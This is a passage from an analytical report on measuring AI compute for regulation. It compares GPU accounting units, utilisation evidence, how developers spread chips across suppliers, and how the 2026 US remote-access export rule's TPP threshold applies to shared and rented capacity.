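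The remedy that Sfiligoi and colleagues propose is to count the cores inside the GPU, as many centres already do for ordinary processors:

**GPU core-hours = sum of (chips × cores per chip × hours held)**

On the precise workflow, output per thousand cores ranged from 1.2 to 3.7 jobs a day. The study puts the remaining spread at about threefold, which is typical of ordinary processors. Its conclusion holds even though its measurements for the faster workflow differ nearly fourfold (0.8 to 3.0 jobs an hour). Core-hours also work well when the hardware itself divides the GPU. The smallest partition of an A100 finished 3.3 jobs a day on the precise workflow, almost exactly a seventh of the whole chip's output, and a job running on such a partition can read its core count.

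Core-hours don't yet work for time-sliced GPUs. Sfiligoi and colleagues knew of no standard way to tell a program how many cores it could rely on. They also acknowledge that a measure designed for one field would be more precise than a count of cores.

This count suits AI training less well than the IceCube jobs, because it covers only general-purpose cores and AI training relies mostly on tensor cores. An RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card, has 10,496 general-purpose cores and an A100 has 6,912, so the RTX 3090 would count for 1.5 times as much. Yet it finished slightly fewer jobs than the A100 even in the IceCube test.

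### Weighting chips by speed

Many research centres keep the GPU-hour and multiply it by a weight for each model of chip. Canada treated all GPUs as equal until its 2023 competition for computing time, which caused trouble both when it awarded time and when jobs ran. In 2024 the Digital Research Alliance of Canada introduced the reference GPU unit, or RGU:

**RGU = 1.6 × 32-bit speed + 1.6 × 16-bit speed + 0.8 × memory**

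Each term is relative to an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, which therefore has a weight of 4.0. An H100 has 3.44 times the A100's 32-bit speed, 3.17 times its 16-bit speed and twice its memory, so its weight is 12.2. The Alliance chose these proportions because about half of its users mainly use 32-bit arithmetic, the other half use 16-bit, and many run short of memory.

The unit allows different kinds of chips to be added together. For 2025–2026, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) had 19,475 RGU-years to award on a platform that serves more than 20,000 researchers. That equals about 1,600 H100s running all year, so the customer in the example briefly held more GPU capacity than Canada's national competition offered.

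Other centres choose different weights. The University of Kentucky's *SLURM Charges* lists its own, with a provisional one for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Here are both sets, rescaled so that the A100 is 1:

| Chip | 16-bit speed | Canadian weight | Kentucky weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (12 GB) | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| V100 (16 GB) | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| A100 (40 GB) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
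| H100 | 3.17 | 3.05 | Not listed |
| H200 | Not listed | Not listed | 3.43 |

The weights for recent chips are close to their relative 16-bit speeds. ACCESS, a US programme that gives researchers time on academic supercomputers, similarly charges three times as much for an H200 as for an A100 on one of its machines. But the weights greatly overstate how much AI work old chips can do. The Canadian weight for a P100 is eight times its relative 16-bit speed, and Kentucky's is sixteen times.

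P100s are still useful for other kinds of research, so neither centre has made a mistake. But the weights give users different incentives. The Alliance estimates that an AI group gets about 7.5 times as much work per RGU from an A100 as from a P100. A group that needs 32-bit arithmetic gets twice as much work per RGU from the P100, because the A100 is only twice as fast but counts as four times as many units.

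Estimating how much AI arithmetic a customer could have done requires a weight based on AI arithmetic alone. TPP comes close, since it excludes memory.

The weights for parts of a chip add up to the weight of the whole chip under some systems but not others. NHR@ZIB, a computing centre in Berlin, charges 600 units an hour for a server with four A100s, 150 for a single GPU, and 21.43 for each of the 28 parts into which the hardware can divide the four GPUs, so the parts add up to the whole. The Canadian system charges for a part by its share of the processing units or its share of the memory, whichever is larger. If one user takes three sevenths of an H100's processing units with half of its memory, and another takes the other four sevenths with the other half, their weights are 6.1 and 7.0, which add up to 13.1, while the weight of the whole chip is 12.2.

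### Reserved time or work done

Research centres mostly charge for what a job keeps from other people, whether or not the job makes use of it. NERSC's *QOSes and Charges*, from a US Department of Energy computing centre in California, gives the formula for its Perlmutter supercomputer:

**charge = hours × servers × queue factor × machine factor**

NERSC counts the servers a job reserved and the hours it ran. If a user reserves 100 servers and leaves 90 idle, NERSC counts all 100 as that user's usage because nobody else could use the idle ones.

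Canada applies the same principle to memory. On its Narval cluster, each A100 comes with 12 processor cores and 124.5 gigabytes of server memory. If a user requests one GPU and 249 gigabytes for a job, the scheduler counts it as two GPUs, because the second GPU would have no memory left. *Job Accounting*, from NCSA, the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, sets out a similar rule for the centre's Delta machine. A job charged for two GPUs may therefore have run on only one.

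This way of charging encourages people to ask only for what they need. A count of operations performed would do the opposite. A customer that held 500 H100s for a month and ran nothing would have a count of zero, even though it had kept everyone else off the chips. Among customers that held the same number of chips, the most efficient would have the highest count.

Operations are still the right unit for comparing a customer's usage with a training threshold, but a provider that doesn't know the utilisation can only give a range. For the example customer, the range is from 5.0 × 10²³ operations at 30% utilisation to 8.3 × 10²³ at 50%.

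Forschungszentrum Jülich in Germany avoids the problem by counting the operations that its hardware could perform. Its supercomputers consist of parts so different that a sum of core-hours means little. The centre's *Apply for computing time* explains that it converts each request into units of 10¹⁸ operations, using the theoretical peak speed of the part requested. By this method, the example customer would have 1.67 × 10²⁴ operations, two and a half times the estimate at 40% utilisation. This is an upper bound on what the customer did in 16-bit arithmetic. Jülich uses operations only to add up requests, and still grants and accounts for time in core-hours.

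### When two customers can borrow the same chips

Suppose two customers of the pool of 4,000 H100s, A and B, have identical contracts that each guarantee 500 chips and allow a maximum of 2,000. Other customers are guaranteed a total of 1,500 chips, which they never lend. The remaining 1,500 chips are not guaranteed to anyone, and both A and B may borrow them.

| Count | A | B | Sum | Most that A and B can hold together |
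|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed quota | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Contract maximum | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| Whole pool | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 2,500 |

Adding the two maximums counts the 1,500 borrowable chips twice. If ten customers could borrow the same chips, adding their maximums would count them ten times. Using the peaks customers actually reached instead of their contractual maximums doesn't solve the problem. If A peaked at 2,000 chips in the first week of the month and B did so in the third, their peaks would add up to 4,000, although together they never held more than 2,500.

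GPU-hours and averages don't have this defect, because no chip-hour belongs to both customers. Each customer would have 468,000 GPU-hours and an average of 650 chips, and the sums, 936,000 and 1,300, would match their combined use.

Kueue's documentation gives a similar small example, with processor cores instead of GPUs. One queue has a quota of 9 cores and may borrow up to 6 more. The other has a quota of 12 and no limit on borrowing. The first can use up to 15 cores and the second up to 21, so their maximums add up to 36 on a cluster with 21 cores.

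The scheduler itself doesn't get confused, because it checks what is free before it starts a job. Kueue's *Cluster Queue* describes the test for a job that needs more than its own queue's unused quota. The job has to fit within the unused quota of the whole group, and it mustn't take its queue over the borrowing limit. In terms of chips, this means:

**chips a customer can add now = the smaller of (its maximum − chips it holds) and (free chips it may use)**

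During B's burst, no borrowable chips are free. If A already holds its 500 guaranteed chips, it can add none, so its access has fallen from 2,000 chips to 500 without any change in its contract. An access-based count that followed this formula would be accurate, but A's count would change whenever B started or finished a job. A could also go over a legal limit because B finished a job.

Splitting the borrowable chips equally between the customers gives the correct total of 2,500, but the 1,250 chips counted for each customer don't match what that customer can use. A can rely on fewer than 1,250 when B is busy and can use more than 1,250 when B is quiet.

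A limit that applies to each customer separately can count the same 2,000 chips for both A and B, because A can train on them one week and B can another week. But adding the two maximums together would count those chips twice. An official might do that to estimate how much capacity a group of customers has, or because one parent company owns both A and B.

### Fair charging and large runs

Research centres designed these methods to share scarce machines fairly and keep them busy. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC application guide* puts "charging" in quotation marks because researchers pay nothing. The charges only determine which group should go next. Several features that suit sharing would make it harder for a government to find large training runs.

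At NERSC, for example, jobs in the regular queue that use at least 128 of Perlmutter's four-GPU servers (512 GPUs) get a 50% discount. NERSC charges 6,096 units for a 48-hour job on 127 servers but 3,072 for one on 128, so an official who ranked jobs by their charges would put the larger job below the smaller one. In another queue, NERSC may interrupt jobs after two hours and charges a quarter of the normal rate for GPU time beyond that point. Projects that have used up their allowance can also run low-priority jobs without charge, however many chips they use.

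Charges elsewhere also depend on policy. In a sample log from NCSA, a job that held one A100 for 443 seconds in the interactive queue was charged 0.25 units, twice the charge for the same time in the ordinary queue. Empire AI, a research computing consortium in New York State, doubles the charge for priority access and halves it for shared access, according to its *Service units and allocations for Alpha+Beta*, so the charge for an hour on the same chip can vary by a factor of four. NERSC's machine factors also account for how scarce a resource is, according to its *Resource usage*. Converting such units back into GPU-hours requires knowing the queue and discount for each job.

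Fair-share schedulers also give less weight to older use. In Canada's scheduler, the weight decays with a half-life, so a group that used more than its share in January can regain its priority by the summer. A regulator would want a run from January to count in full.

Time limits on jobs are another obstacle. NERSC caps most jobs at 48 hours, so a 30-day training run would need at least 15 jobs, each saving its progress for the next. A search for single jobs above a certain size would miss the run unless someone linked the jobs.

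Three German centres classify a project as large-scale if it needs at least 2% of a system's annual output, according to HPCwire's *GCS Highlights Large-Scale Projects Started in November 2022* (2022). That would be 80 chips for a year on a pool of 4,000 H100s, and 2,000 on a pool of 100,000. The threshold identifies users who take up a noticeable part of a machine, but it would be an odd test for dangerous models, because developers could escape it by renting from a larger cloud company.

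Research centres can use units that reveal little about a job because they already know its purpose. Applicants in Canada's competition describe their project in up to ten pages, technical staff check whether the request is reasonable, and other researchers review the methods. A cloud company that rents out chips by the hour usually has no such document, so it would have to infer a training run from its usage records. The logs behind the charges are more useful for this than the charges themselves. NCSA's sample log lists each job's user, name, start time, duration, chip model and number of chips, which is enough to calculate GPU-hours without the billing column.

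## How far do chip counts mislead in practice?

Counting the chips a user holds can overstate how much computing the user did, because many chips spend much of their time idle. A count can also understate the user's computing, because a large user may take a modest number of chips from each of several suppliers. Even a correct count doesn't show whether the chips were used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Researchers have measured idle chips many times, since idle hardware costs its operator money. There is less evidence on how developers spread their chips across suppliers and divide them between uses, and most of it comes from what companies report.

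### Idle chips that look busy

Microsoft's product groups trained models on a shared service called Philly. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) covers 75 days of its logs from late 2017, with 96,260 jobs on thousands of GPUs. Each job had its GPUs to itself, so the scheduler's log shows which GPUs each job held. Jeon and colleagues matched that log with the monitoring system's per-minute hardware readings.

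GPUs assigned to jobs were busy 52% of the time on average. The counter registered a GPU as busy if any of its processing blocks was active, so 52% is an upper bound on utilisation as a share of peak speed, which was probably much lower. An official who saw only the scheduler's log would have concluded that the cluster was well used, since users held most of the GPUs.

The amount of work per chip also depended on where the scheduler placed a job. GPUs running a 16-GPU job were busy 44% of the time on average when the job was placed on two servers, but only 29% when it was spread over eight. In the spread-out jobs, GPUs had to wait for one another's results to cross the network, and they competed with neighbouring jobs. Running two GPUs for an hour counts as two GPU-hours whether or not they share a server. But in a controlled test, two GPUs trained an image-recognition model at 115 images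 per second when both were in one server, and at 74 when they were in separate servers and other jobs were using the same network.

About 31% of Philly's jobs failed or were killed by the user, and those jobs used about 55% of the GPU time. Some of that time was useful, since a researcher may stop a job after learning what they wanted to know. But much of it might not count towards any model's training total, because the EU excludes abandoned experiments.

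These numbers are old, and *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021), which released records from four newer clusters, warns that the Philly data may not reflect modern clusters. Jobs in the newer clusters used more than twice as many GPUs on average and finished much sooner. Part of the difference in duration arises because the Philly records count a job and its retries as one job. If each attempt is counted separately, Philly's average falls to 4.8 hours. Regulators who require reports on jobs above a certain length would also have to decide whether to count retries separately.

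Alibaba's best-known records, which Weng and colleagues analysed in 2022, come from 6,500 GPUs in 1,800 machines that ran both training and inference. *Harvest* (2026), a paper on borrowing spare GPU memory, uses these records because they log how much memory each GPU used. It also collects later measurements. In an inference-only cluster at a major cloud provider, GPUs used 43% of their memory on average, with a median of 29%. ByteDance reported 42%, which rose to 48% after it let programs share GPUs. In Kalos, a cluster for developing language models, half of the GPUs used more than 75% of their memory.

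Memory use is only a rough indicator of how much computation a GPU does, because a chatbot that no one is using can fill a GPU's memory without performing any operations. Still, the high figure for Kalos is consistent with large training runs making fuller use of the chips allocated to them.

More recent work on Alibaba's records examines why chips sit idle while users wait. According to the summary in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026), many idle GPUs are scattered across machines, too far apart on the network or tied up in reservations. Others lack the processor cores they need, a problem that He and colleagues tried to solve by taking GPUs out of their servers. Idle fractions of a GPU now matter little compared with whole GPUs that nobody can use. The paper also describes research on "ghost occupancy", in which Kubernetes lists a GPU as allocated although the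 GPU does no useful work. An access-based count would include those GPUs.

The lowest figures come from universities. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) reports several months of monitoring on a research cluster of 319 GPUs. Half of the jobs kept the GPU's processing blocks less than 5% busy on average, and more than 70% used under a fifth of its memory. These figures count jobs rather than chip time, so they don't show that the cluster was 95% idle. If 99 debugging sessions last ten minutes each and one training run lasts a week, the median job is a debugging session, but the training run accounts for 91% of the time.

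*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026), which studied GPUs that idle in the middle of a running job, cautions that its academic cluster doesn't represent industry, because it has more short jobs, debugging and interactive sessions. Commercial clusters aren't necessarily busier, though. The paper adds that some bottlenecks may be more severe in data centres that specialise in one kind of work.

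Ant Group's figures for rarely used models suggest that idleness is common in commercial inference too. When Shi and colleagues replayed a week of real traffic, 47.8% of GPU time was held by models that had gone at least 60 seconds without a request and could have given up their GPUs. With a 30-second limit, the share was 52.6%. The median gap lasted about a minute, but 59% of the idle time fell in gaps of more than an hour, so much of the idle capacity was free for long enough to be used for other work.

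### The same models on 1,192 chips or 213

If a provider can put idle inference chips to other uses, the number of chips behind a service depends on how well the provider shares them. The clearest case is Alibaba Cloud Model Studio, a marketplace with thousands of models. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 94% of 779 models there received only 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs, or roughly 5,300. On average, a GPU assigned to the popular models handled about 16 times as many requests as one assigned to the unpopular models.

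Unpopular models need so many chips because a GPU can't process requests for different models in one batch. If the system hands over a GPU only when a request is finished, it needs about as many GPUs (or groups of GPUs, for large models) as there are models with a request in progress:

**average number of active models = models × (1 − e^(−requests per second per model × seconds per request))**

The amount of work alone doesn't determine how many chips a service needs. Suppose a service hosts 100 models, each gets 0.037 requests per second, and a request takes 17 seconds. About 46 models are active at a typical moment. Total traffic is only 3.7 requests per second, which one or two GPUs might handle if every request were for the same model.

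Aegaeon gets below 46 by switching a GPU between models partway through their answers. In a laboratory test with 16 GPUs, the ten that generated all but the first token of each answer served up to 70 models.

The widely quoted 82% cut in chips comes from a beta deployment with 47 models. Aegaeon ran them on 213 H20s, an NVIDIA chip for the Chinese market, down from 1,192. GPU utilisation averaged 48.1% over 70 hours, up from between 13.3% and 33.9%. Xiang and colleagues observed no breaches of response-time targets in that period.

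The original number needs some explanation, though. Of the 47 models, 28 were small enough to run on one GPU each, and 19 needed four. One copy of every model therefore takes

28 × 1 + 19 × 4 = 104 GPUs.

If the models were divided among GPUs in the same way before Aegaeon as after it, the original 1,192 GPUs had room for more than eleven copies of each model, on average. The 213 GPUs used with Aegaeon could still hold two. Xiang and colleagues explain that both setups included spare capacity for peaks and breakdowns. Much of the saving therefore seems to come from sharing spare capacity among models, and a provider that started with fewer spare copies would save less.

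There are other reasons not to expect an 82% cut everywhere. Alibaba employees co-wrote the paper, which evaluates their own company's system on a small part of its marketplace. The utilisation figures from before the change cover only the least busy and the busiest instance. The saving also depends on how long customers will wait. In laboratory tests that required responses five times as fast, Aegaeon no longer outperformed a system that keeps up to two models permanently loaded on each GPU.

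Even so, an inspector counting the chips behind these 47 models would have found 5.6 times as many before the change as after it, although customers could use the same models throughout. Alibaba still had the other 979 GPUs and could assign them to other work, so the device-based count for the whole company would be the same.

### Users with chips in many places

The 213 GPUs were in a cluster that spanned more than one region, so an inspector at one data centre would have seen only some of them. Leading AI developers spread their computing much more widely. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD. Its suppliers of computing capacity include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda.

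The research group Epoch AI estimates how much of this capacity each developer uses. It converts every chip into "H100 equivalents" according to peak speed. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Amazon's campus in Indiana, which houses much of Anthropic's computing, had about 500,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Anthropic's total at 1.19 million. Someone who knew only about the Indiana campus would have seen about 42% of what Anthropic used.

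A count by owner would have missed nearly all of Anthropic's compute, because Anthropic owns very little of the hardware it uses. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100 equivalents. The owner is xAI, a competing developer that is now part of SpaceX (some sources call it SpaceXAI), so a registry of owners would credit those chips to xAI instead of Anthropic.

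Sometimes it isn't clear which company a chip's use should count toward. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its cloud customers. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI doesn't control them, although OpenAI gets part of the revenue. Including them might raise the total by about 25%, and by 50% at most.

A developer with chips at several sites can run separate jobs at each, or it can divide one training run among them. Dividing a run is harder because the chips normally exchange results after every step. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each group of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results, so much less data has to travel between sites.

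A site-by-site count can understate a large run that is split between sites. A run of 10²⁶ operations over 100 days needs about 29,200 H100s at 40% utilisation. If the developer divides it equally among ten sites, each site has 2,920 chips and performs 10²⁵ operations. A rule covering sites with at least 5,000 chips would apply if the whole run took place at one site, but would cover none of the ten. An inspector who sees only one of the ten sites would understate the run tenfold, while someone who can add up the developer's use across suppliers would get the full total.

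It is hard to tell how often this happens at the largest scale. Anthropic's contracts show that it buys from many suppliers, but not that it has trained any one model across them. According to Tom's Hardware, the filing gives no breakdown by chip type and doesn't disclose how Anthropic decides what goes to training, research and customers.

### Training, experiments or customers

Suppose an official correctly learns that a developer uses 300,000 chips. It would be natural to picture one enormous training run, but spending figures suggest otherwise. Epoch AI used press reports on OpenAI's finances to estimate how the company divided its computing budget in 2024:

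| Use of computing, OpenAI, 2024 | Spending | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | About $0.5 billion | About 7% |
| Experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research | About $4.5 billion | About 66% |
| Running models for users | $1.8 billion | About 26% |

An official who assumed that all of OpenAI's spending went on final training runs, the runs that produce the versions a company releases, would have overestimated spending on those runs by a factor of about 14. The figures are rough because they come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. The documents also spread $1 billion of research costs over several years, and Epoch AI had to guess that this meant $2 billion of computing in two years' worth of payments.

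OpenAI could have been an exception, so in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) looked at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the operations behind each released model and converted them into GPU-hours with an assumed utilisation, usually 15 to 35%. They then multiplied the GPU-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 each.

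| Developer | R&D spending on computing | Share that went to final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's spending figure leaves out hardware the company owns, so its true share may be lower than the table suggests. But the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of two or more for final runs to make up most of the spending at any of the three companies.

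Spending on compute also differs from the number of operations performed. Denain and Wu point out that chips tend to be less busy during research, when jobs fail and people stop to debug, than in a final run. If OpenAI's final runs ran at 30% utilisation and its other research at 15%, the final runs would account for about 18% of R&D operations instead of 9.6%. A count of GPU-hours would therefore understate the final runs' share of the work, though they would still be a minority.

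The split between R&D and inference can change quickly. Epoch AI reports that R&D took the larger share of OpenAI's computing in 2024, but that the two were about even in 2025. Anthropic moved the other way. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers took at most 44% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later, even though spending on serving them more than doubled. Anthropic's filing describes its computing capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so an inspector could not sort the chips into training and inference by walking through its data centres.

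Company accounts don't fully separate training from inference either. Anthropic groups training and research with its staff's own use of Claude, which is inference. That category, which excludes spending on customers and free users, came to at least $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

How much this matters depends on what the official wants to know. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 40 hours if the company could use them all in one run. Chips now used to answer questions therefore belong in the count for a rule about what a developer *could* train, but not in an estimate of what it *did* train.

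### Totals and users

Sharing chips has little effect on the accuracy of total capacity counts. Errors in those counts come mainly from the delay between selling a chip and switching it on. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. Counting sales would have overstated the world's working capacity by 25% with the three-month delay and 67% with the six-month delay.

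Estimates of who used the chips are another matter. These are Epoch AI's figures for five developers in December 2025, in H100 equivalents, with ranges that it considers 90% likely to contain the true number:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
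| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because at that time it mostly used its own two data centres in Memphis, so the number of chips there was close to the number it used. The ranges are widest for the laboratories inside Google and Meta. Their parent companies own very large fleets of chips and divide them among AI research, advertising, recommendations and, at Google, cloud customers. Epoch AI attributes its uncertainty to not knowing how the companies divide them. Counting by ownership would credit Google DeepMind with all of Google's chips, about 5 million H100 equivalents, which is three times the median estimate, and would credit OpenAI with almost none.

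Chip counts mislead more for small tenants because there are fewer jobs to average over. Among the 16-GPU jobs that Philly spread across eight servers, half kept their GPUs busy less than 26% of the time, but one in ten kept them busy more than 65% of the time. Such differences largely cancel out across thousands of jobs, so an official who knows the average can estimate the work of a whole pool fairly well. For one tenant, an estimate based on that average could be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction.

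A chip count is therefore a poor measure of a small tenant's work. It is also unreliable for a shared inference fleet. Alibaba's count, for example, changed by a factor of 5.6 while the models on offer stayed the same. The count is also unreliable for any developer that uses chips at several sites when an official can see the chips at only one.

A chip count works much better when one developer keeps a large cluster busy with a single run. One example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and a third-party estimate to put the training cluster at between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s, and it put the length of the run at between 90 and 165 days. At 40% utilisation, the two low figures give 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and the two high figures give 5.6 × 10²⁶. Both totals are above the 10²⁶ threshold in the US state laws, although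 at 30% utilisation the lower one would fall just below it. An outsider could have been fairly confident that the run was above the threshold without seeing a scheduler's log. To narrow the range, the outsider would need the dates of the run as well as a better chip count, since the longest estimated run is nearly twice the length of the shortest.

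## How does the US remote-access rule count rented capacity?

Since October 2023, US export rules have required a licence to ship advanced AI chips to any country if the chips are "for an entity" headquartered in China. The wording didn't mention rental, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that Chinese companies could still use the same chips by renting capacity in data centres abroad, including in South-East Asia.

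The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this gap with an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule applies immediately, but the agency still collects comments and can revise the text. Comments are due by 18 January 2027 according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), or by 19 January according to National Law Review, perhaps because the 18th is a public holiday.

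The rule applies aggregate TPP, a unit BIS designed for hardware, to capacity that a tenant uses over a network. Anyone with a list of the chips can calculate the total when a Chinese company rents a whole building, but if the company shares a pool with forty other tenants, someone first has to decide which chips to count.

### What needs a licence

The new § 744.24 of the export regulations doesn't ban rentals. It requires a licence for the chips, and whether a supplier needs one depends on who will use the data centre remotely. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the requirement applies when all of the following are true:

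1. A supplier exports advanced AI chips or the servers that contain them, re-exports them, or transfers them within a foreign country.
2. The supplier knows that they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP.
3. The access is "to or for" companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

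Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. "Covered company" here means a business with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of these countries, such as a Chinese group's subsidiary in Paris. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't escape the rule by avoiding certainty.

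The threshold is low in terms of hardware. These are the largest amounts that stay within it, based on the TPP figures in National Law Review:

| Hardware | TPP of one unit | Most units within 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 222 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 3 |

The threshold applies to the access that covered companies get, not to the size of the shipment. If a data centre already rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese developer, a supplier needs a licence to send the data centre 16 more. Section 744.24 doesn't require a licence to send even 10,000 chips to a data centre that no covered company uses.

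Other parts of the rule count only the hardware. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, whoever rents the chips, because BIS considers these countries likely places for diversion to China. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report its shipments each month, including each product's TPP and quantity.

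### Linked data centres

A provider can't stay under the threshold simply by spreading a tenant's chips over several buildings, because the 12 million TPP can be in one data centre or across "linked data centers". Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers sites connected by a network to "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". The link can be digital or physical. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes such sites as a single pooled resource.

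Suppose a provider rents 400 H100s at each of three sites to a covered company. Each site provides 6.3 million TPP. If one scheduler moves the company's jobs among the sites, the total is 19.0 million TPP and the supplier of new chips needs a licence. If each site has its own scheduler and stores only local data, the provider has a good argument that the sites are separate.

This definition depends on how the operator runs its sites. The earlier US rules defined a cluster by its location or network speed, and a company could have stayed outside the 2024 draft by slowing a cable. Slowing the cable wouldn't keep the company outside this definition if its scheduler still balanced jobs between the sites. Microsoft's Singularity, which treats accelerators around the world as one cluster, is close to a textbook case of linked data centres.

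The definition works less well when the tenant links the data centres. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of five unrelated cloud companies. Each company provides 11.1 million TPP, just under the threshold, but the developer has 3,500 chips with a total of 55.4 million. The companies share nothing, so their data centres don't look linked. But the developer could install its own scheduler and balance its work across all five. The data centres would then behave like one pool for that tenant, and the companies might not know.

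### Four readings of "access"

Take the pool of 4,000 H100s from the earlier example, and suppose that it is in Germany and that the customer is a covered company. The customer is guaranteed 500 chips and may borrow idle ones up to a total of 2,000. It held 500 chips for 27 days of the month and 2,000 for three. Whether the pool's supplier needs a licence depends on what "access" means:

| Reading of "access" | H100s | Aggregate TPP | Above 12 million? |
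|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed quota | 500 | 7.9 million | No |
| Average over the month | 650 | 10.3 million | No |
| Peak, or contract maximum | 2,000 | 31.7 million | Yes |
| Whole pool | 4,000 | 63.3 million | Yes |

Law firms' summaries of the rule don't give a method for counting chips that pass between tenants, and their wording suggests different methods. Katten advises data centres to track the compute "allocated per customer group", which sounds like a quota or a record of chips assigned. WilmerHale writes of the access that companies "receive", which is closer to what the customer actually held. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) refers to "accessible computing power", which suggests the contract maximum. Greenberg Traurig writes that the threshold "counts aggregate capacity" across linked sites, which,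 taken literally, might mean the whole pool. These are short summaries for clients, and the lawyers probably weren't choosing between scheduling methods.

The whole-pool reading is the easiest to reject. A covered company that rented one GPU for an afternoon would count as having access to all 4,000 in the pool, so one small tenant could trigger a licence requirement for any large data centre. The threshold would then apply to the data centre's size, but the regulation refers to the access it provides to particular companies. The reading is more reasonable if a tenant's contract sets no maximum and the tenant can use the whole pool when demand is low.

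Counting only the guaranteed quota has the opposite fault. A provider could guarantee a customer no chips but lend it 2,000 every day, and the count would still be zero. That seems inconsistent with a rule about what a data centre "is providing".

An average would include borrowed chips, but it would depend on the averaging period. This customer's average is 18.1 million TPP over a week that includes the burst and 8.1 million over a year with no other burst. Aggregate TPP is a sum of peak speeds and doesn't account for how long the chips are used, so it gives no basis for choosing a week over a year.

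The peak and the contract maximum fit the rule's wording best. A supplier has to decide before it ships whether the data centre "will provide" too much access, when there is a contract but no log of the month's use yet. The peak can still be lower than the maximum. If the pool is usually crowded, a customer with a maximum of 2,000 chips might never hold more than 700 (11.1 million TPP). A supplier who saw the contract would know that the customer is allowed to use 2,000 chips, but would have to guess how likely that many are to be idle.

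On either of these readings, the length of the rental doesn't matter. A covered company that rents 7,000 H100s for one month has more than nine times the threshold and uses about 5.0 million GPU-hours, while one that rents 757 all year is under the threshold and uses 6.6 million.

A provider could avoid most of the ambiguity by programming a hard cap into the scheduler. If a covered company can never hold more than 757 H100s across all linked sites, its quota, average, peak and maximum are all below 12 million TPP. With a cap, though, chips may sit idle while the customer waits.

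### One covered company or all of them

Two descriptions of the rule suggest different ways to count a pool shared by several covered tenants. National Law Review describes the test as access provided to "companies" in the plural, which suggests adding up all covered tenants. Katten describes the trigger as more than 12 million TPP for "a" company and recommends keeping a total for each customer group, which suggests counting unrelated companies separately.

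Twenty Chinese start-ups that each rent 50 H100s have 1,000 between them, or 15.8 million TPP. That total is over the threshold, although each start-up has only 0.8 million. A provider that follows Katten's advice would have twenty small numbers in its records and might not notice the total.

If the plural reading is right, adding up also brings back the problem of counting borrowable chips twice. In the earlier example, customers A and B were each guaranteed 500 chips and could each hold up to 2,000, but they shared the chips they could borrow:

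| Count for A and B together | H100s | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed quotas | 1,000 | 15.8 million |
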